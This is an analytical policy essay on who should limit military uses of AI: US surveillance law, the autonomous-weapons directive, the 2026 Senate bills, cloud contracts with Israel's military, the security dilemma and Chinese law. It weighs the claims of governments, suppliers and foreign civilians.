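Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after Senate investigators revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades. The act generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the country for intelligence purposes. A section added later lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, but they may not use it to target Americans. The act would stop the agency from tapping the residents' phones or intercepting their messages, but not from buying the broker's file, because buying data is not interception. In 2015 Congress also banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but that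 ban covers only records the government orders companies to produce.

A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government in most circumstances, but it does not cover brokers that obtain and resell similar data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed this gap. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. That same month, Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but brokers may still sell that data to the Pentagon.

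The remaining limits come from the executive branch. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect information on Americans only for authorized purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves. Under the Defense Department's procedures, data that anyone can buy counts as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect. The procedures also call for extra care with large collections that contain a lot of information on Americans, though, and in 2024 the director of national intelligence added rules for sensitive commercial data. These rules might well stop an agency that wanted a whole city's records without a specific reason. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its location database, and had received it five times in two and a half years.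 But a president can rewrite an executive order without asking Congress, and residents cannot sue to enforce one.

On February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans "illegal" in a statement that Newswav quotes. That is true of tapping phones without a court order. But if "surveillance" includes building profiles from purchased records, much of it is probably legal, and internal rules are the main limit on it.

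### Who can change the rules on autonomous weapons

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing and controls that operators can understand. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

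A contributor to DefenseScoop (2026) complained that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves agencies and companies to interpret the rules for themselves. For those who want a statute, the greater weakness is that the department can amend or cancel the directive without a vote. Congress would hear of the change but would have to pass a bill to reverse it. The law of armed conflict would still forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, but no treaty expressly requires a human decision on each attack.

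### The bills of 2026

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills, the first of which Slotkin introduced in March 2026. Democrats sponsored all six, and a Republican, Tom Cotton, joined in sponsoring one.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, from spying on people in the United States without a legal reason, and from killing without appropriate human judgment |
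| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | Makes a named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack; requires tests with civilians realistically present |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Requires senior approval for "high-consequence actions"; restricts AI in nuclear targeting |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Requires testing and certification; sorts systems by how much human judgment they need |
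| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Requires commanders to understand a weapon's context and the department to keep targeting records |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | Requires the department to study how AI affects its personnel's skills and judgment |

Several of these bans have exceptions. Under Senator Slotkin's bill, the secretary could waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than a trained human. Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if a human supervises them continuously and Congress does not object. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft said it was misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI. The criticism is fair, but Slotkin and her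 colleagues mostly support military AI and want to exclude a few uses. Slotkin's office (2026) describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*.

The sponsors saw the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill, as their best chance. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand had no co-sponsors but planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments. Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her provisions in its starting draft, and told NOTUS that this would show agreement between the parties.

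The committee finished its version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and borrows a good deal from Kelly's. Humans would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, and the department would have to record how the weapons chose targets. The draft would put the directive's review process into law. It would also ban the same three uses as Slotkin's bill, and Just Security notes that it drops her waiver. A drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator would seem to fail these tests, although the directive can allow one. A Republican-led committee thus approved a weapons restriction close to the one for which the department had punished Anthropic, though the same draft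 urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

The committee's protections against surveillance are weaker. The Arms Control Association found them less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A ban of this kind may or may not cover the data-broker example, depending on what counts as a legal reason for monitoring someone. It would prevent the agency from profiling a whole city if the agency needed a reason specific to each person, but would change little if its general authority to buy data were enough. MeriTalk describes another bill that would stop the department from using AI to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections, but the purchase in the example probably doesn't violate any.

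The House version of the defence bill is looser. It would order the department to update Directive 3000.09 with new requirements on testing, training and human intervention. The updated directive would have to cover not only weapons that choose their own targets but also AI that recommends targets, which is the kind the military already uses most. But the department would still write the rule and could later change the details.

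Just Security finds five kinds of safeguard in the Senate bills, none of which concerns a supplier's own restrictions. If Congress enacted the Senate draft, Anthropic would have less need for its two red lines, but it would still be unclear whether a firm may ask for limits stricter than the law. Rozenshtein would allow the firm to ask and the government to buy elsewhere. Michael's remark implies that a supplier may insist only on the limits Congress has passed. Supporters of a statute need to choose between these positions, because a law that permits a use does not help a firm that objects to that use.

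None of this was law in early December. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the bill with a measure to keep the government open. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the text might appear that weekend. Negotiators could still have dropped the AI provisions. If Congress passes none of these bills before the new Congress convenes on January 3, they all lapse and their sponsors have to start again.

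### Public opinion

Pollsters have asked more often about trust in institutions, or about the weapons themselves, than about who should decide. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, asking how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI in the public's best interests. They found that 49% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the US military, and 44% in technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about Congress by name, but Gallup did in June 2025, when it asked a national sample of adults how much confidence they had in various institutions. Gallup found that 62% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, about a quarter in large technology companies, and only 10% in Congress.

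These figures are awkward for anyone who wants Congress to decide, but Gallup's question was not about AI, and people who think Congress does its job badly may still think the job belongs to Congress. In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for Human Rights Watch, asking how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Overall, 61% were opposed and 21% in favour, and in the United States 55% were opposed. Such answers depend on the context. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were much more willing to develop these weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them too. All these surveys predate the dispute with Anthropic, and none included a question on whether the president, Congress or the supplier should decide.

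### Whether Congress can act in time

New models appear every few months, while a law can take years. In February the leaders of the Senate's armed services and defence spending panels only wrote a letter urging Anthropic and the department to keep talking, which arrived as the talks were about to end. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the Senate could have held hearings. A dispute that had little to do with the AI rules later held them up. In July, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), Senate Democrats blocked the bill that contained the rules because of how the Trump administration was handling the Iran war.

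But Congress doesn't have to keep up with every model if it makes rules about uses. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons will make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for those of 2026. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has aged badly because Congress defined surveillance largely by the methods of 1978, such as wiretaps. Congress can also revise its rules every year in the defence bill. Lawfare notes that most successful federal legislation on AI since late 2022 has passed as part of that bill. Presidents find it hard to veto, and when Trump did so in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

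Germany gives its parliament a more direct role and has accepted longer delays. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, has to approve any defence contract worth more than €25 million. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts would have needed such a vote at its $200 million ceiling. In 2018 the committee approved the lease of Heron TP drones from Israel on condition that they came without weapons, and the governing parties promised a separate debate about arming them. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the government, refused to support arming the drones. The committee approved missiles for them only in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

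German troops therefore waited about four years for a weapon that American forces had used since 2001. Supporters of armed drones argued throughout that the delay put soldiers at risk. But the decision lasted, because the Social Democrats were leading the government by the time it armed the drones. American legislators could copy the spending threshold, but it might work differently for them. In a parliamentary system the government normally controls the committee, so the committee can block a purchase mainly when the governing parties disagree. A vote on a purchase also doesn't determine how the military will use a general-purpose model years later.

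### Classified use

Statutes are not always as open as supporters of legislation suggest, and Congress can't enforce limits on uses it doesn't know about. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anyone could read the provision, but a special court's interpretation of it was secret, and many members of Congress voted to renew it without understanding how the agency was using it. The programme became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about it.

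The same case also shows that a statute can help end a programme after a leak. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the programme, and Congress ended it the following month. If the only limit had been a contract clause, the supplier would have had to discover the breach and decide whether to complain. The 2026 bills are meant to make discovery more likely. The Senate committee's draft would set up a record of AI failures and near misses, and the bill that MeriTalk describes would protect staff who report misuse. But the committee would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work, and the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

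### When a majority permits what some think wrong

Congress might study these questions carefully and still allow uses that Amodei, or an engineer, thinks seriously wrong. A vote would give the government authority to go ahead, but it would not show that the objectors were mistaken. Rozenshtein's position leaves them free to refuse if they accept losing the contract or the job. But Amodei could no longer say that the law had merely failed to catch up with AI, and on Rozenshtein's view a firm would have much less reason to use its bargaining power to stop the government from doing what Congress has allowed.

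Voters who lose such a vote can campaign to reverse it, and the courts can strike down a law that violates their constitutional rights. People outside the United States mostly have neither remedy. The surveillance bans in the 2026 bills protect people inside the country. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the department to assess likely harm to civilians before deploying an AI system.

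## The interests of other countries and their people

Armies will mostly use AI to watch foreigners, and sometimes to kill them, but none of the people who might set limits on this are accountable to those foreigners. American voters choose the president and Congress, shareholders choose a company's directors, and the Google staff in London who want a say in its decisions can speak only for themselves. Elections will not settle how much harm a country may do to outsiders for its own benefit, so philosophers and diplomats have proposed other limits.

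### Partiality and its limits

Few people think a government should treat everyone in the world alike. David Miller argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that members of a nation share a way of life and depend on one another, so they owe each other more than they owe strangers. A government also taxes its citizens and may send them to war, and in return they can expect it to put their safety first. Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone matters more than anyone else. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he compares states to doctors in a hospital. Patients do better when each has one doctor responsible for them than when every doctor divides the day equally among all the patients, and people likewise do better if each has a state responsible for them.

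The safety of allies is a further reason for partiality toward the United States. Japan and Estonia would be in more danger if American forces were weaker, so a contract that strengthens those forces may help well over a hundred million people who have no vote in American elections. But this reason justifies only the military uses of AI that protect those people.

These arguments show that a government may help its own people first. Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that they do not weaken its duty not to harm anyone else. A mother may pay for her own child's schooling and not a neighbour's, but she may not injure the neighbour's child to improve her own child's chances. Goodin adds that governments must sometimes treat foreigners more carefully than citizens, since a government may draft its own citizens but not another country's.

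The difficult cases arise when an army protects its own people by endangering foreigners. The philosopher Asa Kasher, who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state may put its soldiers' lives ahead of those of foreign civilians in territory it doesn't control, because soldiers are citizens in uniform. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that an army must take as much care with civilians on the other side as it would if they were its own citizens, even if this puts its soldiers at greater risk.

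Margalit and Walzer's test is easy to apply to software. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises Israeli-Palestinian press reports about Lavender, an AI system that flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputes this and says such systems only assist analysts. If the source is right, it is hard to believe the army would have accepted the same check for a suspect in a Tel Aviv apartment block. On killing, Margalit and Walzer have the better argument, and the law of armed conflict is closer to their view, since it protects civilians whatever their nationality.

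### Red lines drawn around Americans

Amodei defended both of Anthropic's restrictions mainly by pointing to harm to Americans. The first restriction covered only surveillance of Americans. In defending the second, he warned that unreliable autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians, but he didn't mention the people the military would aim them at. OpenAI's surveillance clause also singles out Americans for protection, leaving foreigners abroad with only the little protection that American law already gives them.

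Foreign critics attacked this distinction long before Anthropic adopted it. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil told the UN General Assembly that American interception of Brazilians' communications broke international law. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The European Union's highest court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, partly because Europeans had too little protection from American intelligence agencies.

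In 2026, some of the sharpest foreign criticism of military AI came from people who build it, and little of it concerned Americans' privacy. DeepMind's union organizers objected to both Israeli and American military use. Sofia Liguori, the Italian engineer who resigned, told Biddle that she would not help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Anthropic's two restrictions would not have satisfied her, because they allow most military uses.

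A government's power over the people who live under it is a better defence of the line around domestic surveillance than citizenship is. A government can arrest and prosecute those people, and a ruling party can spy on its opponents to stay in power. The US government can't do most of that to a Norwegian in Norway. But this reasoning protects anyone under a state's control, citizen or not. It would cover Palestinians in the West Bank, where the Israeli army can search homes and detain people who have no vote in Israeli elections. The restriction on autonomous weapons is less parochial than Amodei's argument for it, since the civilians near a target, who would gain most from it, are usually foreign.

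### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a military supplier

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles give states a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and companies a responsibility to respect human rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them, and his former legal adviser Rachel Davis calls them "authoritative guidance" (Davis, in *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and conflict-affected areas*).

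A company first makes a public commitment and builds it into its contracts and procedures. Before signing with an army, it should find out whom its product could hurt, partly by consulting the people at risk or those who can speak for them. *Responsible business conduct in conflict-affected areas* (Íñigo Álvarez, 2024) discusses the "heightened" due diligence that war calls for, in which the company must also study the conflict and its own effect on it. The company has to repeat this process because, as a report to the United Nations General Assembly points out, war may break out where it already operates.

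The company then works out how closely it is connected to any harm. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, suggests asking whether the company's activities are connected to a harm, whether they make it more likely, and whether they would be enough to cause it on their own. A firm that sells an army ordinary office software is at most linked to an unlawful air strike. If its engineers adapt a model to choose the targets, it probably contributes to the harm. An AI supplier would rarely cause such a harm alone, because soldiers still have to act on the model's output.

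The more closely a company is involved in a harm, the more it has to do. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help repair the damage. If it is only linked to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer ("leverage" in the Principles) and consider leaving if that fails. Leaving can also do damage, and SaferGlobe's *Enhanced Human Rights Due Diligence (HRDD+)* warns companies to consider whether equipment they leave behind could end up with people who commit abuses. Throughout, the company should check whether its measures work and report on them publicly.

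The official commentary on the Principles places this responsibility "over and above" compliance with national law, so a supplier cannot excuse its part in an abuse by saying that the customer's government allowed it. A contract for "any lawful use" settles what the customer may do, but the company still has to decide whether to supply that customer. No court enforces the Principles, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Risky Business* describes as soft law. The law of war, however, can bind companies and executives directly. Swedish prosecutors relied on such law when they charged the former chief executive and former chairman of the oil company Lundin with complicity in war crimes in Sudan, which both men deny. A 2024 European Union directive made some due diligence compulsory, but it hardly covers what customers do with a product.

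The Principles also apply to the company's home government. Under Principle 7, which *The State Duty to Protect Human Rights* (Backer, 2024) analyses clause by clause, states should help companies in conflict areas avoid abuses and should deny public support to those that are involved in gross abuses and won't cooperate. This works badly when the home government is the customer, because it would have to warn its supplier about the risks of working for it.

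### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI for an initial seven years. Israel's Finance Ministry announced at the time that the deal would serve the "defense establishment" (The Intercept, 2024). Google has maintained that Nimbus is not meant for classified work or for military work involving weapons or intelligence. It repeated this when The Intercept (2024) asked about two Nimbus customers that make weapons, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries.

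The fullest account of the contract comes from Finance Ministry documents leaked to the Guardian, which reported on them in October 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to their article, which The Wire republished, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service in the catalogue as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo, the companies agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. They reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept this.

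The documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must, within 24 hours, pay Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is +1, and 3,900 would mean Italy. If that payment would break the court's order, the company pays 100,000 shekels, which reveals that some country has the data but not which one. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, and Amazon denied having any process to get around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry dismissed as baseless the insinuation that it makes companies break the law. Google would not say which of Israel's demands were in the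 final contract.

If the leaked terms are accurate, Nimbus is very close to an "any lawful use" contract, except that Israeli law sets the limits. Defending such contracts on the grounds that an elected government is accountable to voters works for Israeli citizens, but not for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who cannot vote out the government whose law decides what the army may do with their data. Under those terms, Google and Amazon also gave up the leverage that the Guiding Principles expect a company to use, and they had some warning of the risk. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Statement on the implications of the Guiding Principles* (2014) had already addressed business connected with Israeli settlements. Google's lawyers and policy staff had also warned before the signing that its cloud might facilitate abuses, according to press reports cited by the EFF,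 an American digital rights group.

Evidence of what Israel has done with the two companies' services is patchy. An Israeli commander said that the technology firms' cloud and AI services had given the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. On November 16, 2026, the Guardian reported that in early 2024 the army had moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the leaked documents don't show how accurate a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether any match led to an arrest. Amazon said it cannot see what its customers do.

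Despite employee protests, neither company has announced any change to the contract. The EFF wants both companies to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus and to suspend services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for proof. The Guiding Principles support the first demand, since due diligence is meant to find risks early. The second is harder to apply, because almost any army at war, including one defending its country against an invasion, creates such a risk. A company would do better to apply it service by service. Facial recognition used on an occupied population is a much stronger candidate for suspension than a payroll system.

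### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplied the Israeli military under separate contracts on its usual terms, which allowed it to withdraw. In May 2025, after complaints from staff and the public, Microsoft (2025) said internal and outside reviewers had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It admitted that it could not see how customers use its software on their own machines.

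On August 6 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. The system reportedly captured millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. According to leaked papers, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Dutch servers, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

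To respect the customer's privacy, Covington examined only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and did not open the files. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". The rule he applied forbids mass surveillance of civilians in any country, so it protects people whom Anthropic's restriction on domestic surveillance does not cover.

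The withdrawal was narrow, as Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and many licences for Windows and Office continued. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon, so Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably didn't stop it. Defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, although the ministry reportedly wants to renew a smaller Microsoft contract at the end of 2026. The withdrawal may also have had an unintended effect on an American prosecution. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the withdrawal was complicating the case against a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. The man had asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings.

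In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the earlier findings. The company promised stricter review before national security contracts, closer control of how staff in some countries handle security clearances, regular policy reviews as conflicts change, clearer guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for their concerns. The head of Microsoft Israel had left the month before. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, investigators had looked at divided loyalties among the Tel Aviv staff and found that several people managing Unit 8200's projects had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

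In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on whether Microsoft's due diligence works. A new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), points out that journalists discovered the misuse and Microsoft's own checks did not. It overstates the case in saying that Microsoft confirmed the Guardian's claims, since Microsoft confirmed only some of them and never looked at the recordings. But the main criticism is fair. Microsoft followed the Guiding Principles reasonably well once it knew of a problem, but it learned of the problem from a newspaper with sources inside an intelligence service. A supplier can't count on the press to uncover misuse, particularly on classified networks.

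### The security dilemma

Foreign governments also react to one another's weapons. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. A state arms only to defend itself but frightens its neighbour into arming too, so both end up poorer and no safer. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The first number in each cell shows how well A does and the second how well B does, with 4 the best result.

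| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if neither builds. But if A expects B to build, A should build too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it builds, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. If being caught unprepared were a disaster worth −3 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above five sixths. Two peaceful countries could then both build only because neither was sure enough that the other would hold back.

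Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. General-purpose AI meets the second condition, since the same model can plan an evacuation or an air strike. A rival can photograph missile silos by satellite, but it has no easy way to confirm that the United States follows a policy of keeping a human in control of its weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum, which includes plans for AI in battle management, gives China reason to assume the worst, and Chinese military programmes give Americans reason to do the same. Rivals can still agree on narrow limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can easily verify that the other complies.

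The model doesn't fit a rival that wants to conquer. If B would gain 5 from building while A held back, B would build whatever A did, and A's restraint would only expose it. People who think China intends to take Taiwan by force see American military AI this way, and they can't use a payoff table to find out whether they are right about China's intentions. The model also doesn't fit uses that frighten nobody abroad. Beijing loses no security if the Pentagon automates its payroll or profiles American citizens, so Anthropic's restriction on domestic surveillance hardly affects an arms race, while its restriction on autonomous weapons does. The model also explains little about Nimbus or Unit 8200, because the Palestinians under surveillance have no comparable military AI to build or give up.

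### Allies that depend on American suppliers

Allies may gain from American strength, but they also depend on American decisions. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to a US government imagery service. When US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, customers in friendly countries lost access to them too.

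Some governments had already begun to look for other suppliers. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to models from the French company Mistral, running on French infrastructure. France also planned to move civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a state-built service by 2027. At Davos that month, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies. Other allies have accepted more dependence. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven in 2025, and Britain's defence ministry signed a partnership with Palantir the same year.

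Israel tried to solve the problem through its Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon. The companies built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach, according to The Decoder. The contract's terms may stop the companies from withdrawing on their own initiative, but they can't stop Washington from ordering them to. For an ally, the dispute between Hegseth and Amodei is about which of two Americans may restrict its tools. A domestic supplier would remove both risks, but its model might be weaker.

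### What China requires of its firms

Chinese firms have much less freedom to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to hand over data that security agencies request in lawful investigations. A 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. The government's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages private companies and universities to develop technology for the armed forces.

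Chinese officials reply that the intelligence law also requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights. Huawei, the telecoms company, submitted a legal opinion in 2018 arguing that Chinese law did not oblige it to put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered that the law's exact wording matters little when no court can effectively restrain the party and the state. His answer is convincing. Anthropic could refuse in public and sue in two courts, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing either.

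Not every Chinese firm works for the army. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent, but many of the winners were newer firms with no reported state ownership, and these presumably wanted the business. A few Chinese companies have set limits on military use of their products. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022 to keep its products out of combat, and that year the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four others in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled Unitree's, though the company said it did not sell to the army.

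Chinese companies have lost foreign customers because their government can compel them to cooperate, although American officials can argue that a rival with this power will get new AI into service faster. When Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G network in 2018, it cited the risk from suppliers subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". If Washington can force American AI firms to drop their own limits, foreign buyers have some reason to have the same concern about them.

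## Whether a given AI contract serves the national interest

American and Chinese officials both invoke national security when they demand help from technology firms, and Amodei argued that his refusal protected American troops. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) argued that people who want opposite things can all appeal to national security because the phrase lets them give an attractive name to the policy they already favour. One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route whose purpose was mainly economic. Its supporters cited its value for wartime defence, while some opponents said that an enemy could easily attack it.

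Wolfers thought the phrase "national security" had a meaning, and he defined security as the absence of threats to what a nation already values, or of fear that those values will be attacked. A nation can have more or less of it, and each addition means giving up something else, such as tax money or social benefits, so at some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. People also disagree about the means. After the First World War, France and Woodrow Wilson both hoped to prevent another German attack, but France wanted to keep Germany weak and Wilson wanted to treat it fairly. Wolfers concluded that anyone who appeals to national security should specify how much of it they want and how they intend to get it.

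A government that says the national interest requires a company to supply its model without limits is assuming that the model's capability matters to security, that the military needs this supplier to get that capability, that the supplier's limits reduce it, and that removing the limits would do more good than harm. A contract can still be a sensible purchase if one of these assumptions is false. For example, an army may buy good trucks from a firm it could easily replace, but it could not then say that the country's safety depended on that firm accepting its terms.

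### How much AI speeds up planning

The war with Iran is the best evidence that AI matters to military operations. The US air and missile campaign began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Staff plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

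In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed on television that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, his figures imply a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the system, so his claim needs independent confirmation. But even if the true saving is only a tenth as large, commanders could respond much sooner to a surprise attack or a launcher that keeps moving.

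Sankar's figure also implies that the planner spends about 14 seconds on each strike, less than the 20 seconds Israeli staff reportedly spent on each target from Lavender. Sankar describes targeting as a process and denies that AI picks the targets, so other people may check them before or after the planner does, but if they don't, nobody has time to notice a mistake.

The evidence for Claude itself is thinner. Claude was one part of Maven, which also depends on military databases, mapping software and older image-recognition programs, so Maven's success does not establish how much Claude contributed. Press reports also linked Claude to the capture of Maduro, but the raid might have gone just as well without it. Still, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded Anthropic's account that its government customers had only ever given it positive feedback on Claude's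 performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions. Hegseth's praise for the model is consistent with that account.

Budgets show how much officials expect from AI, but they are weak evidence of its usefulness, because armed forces have spent heavily on weapons that disappointed them. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the defence budget for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. The request for 2027 contains $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone. The two figures cover different things, so comparing them does not show how much AI spending has grown. The group's budget would grow by 24,000%, which implies about $230 million the year before, but it would still be less than 4% of a total request of $1.5 trillion. Much of this money is for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, whereas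 the four AI model contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million together.

Officials also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. They were still some months behind late in 2026. Taking six months to put a new model into service would use up most of that lead, so officials have good reason to worry about delay.

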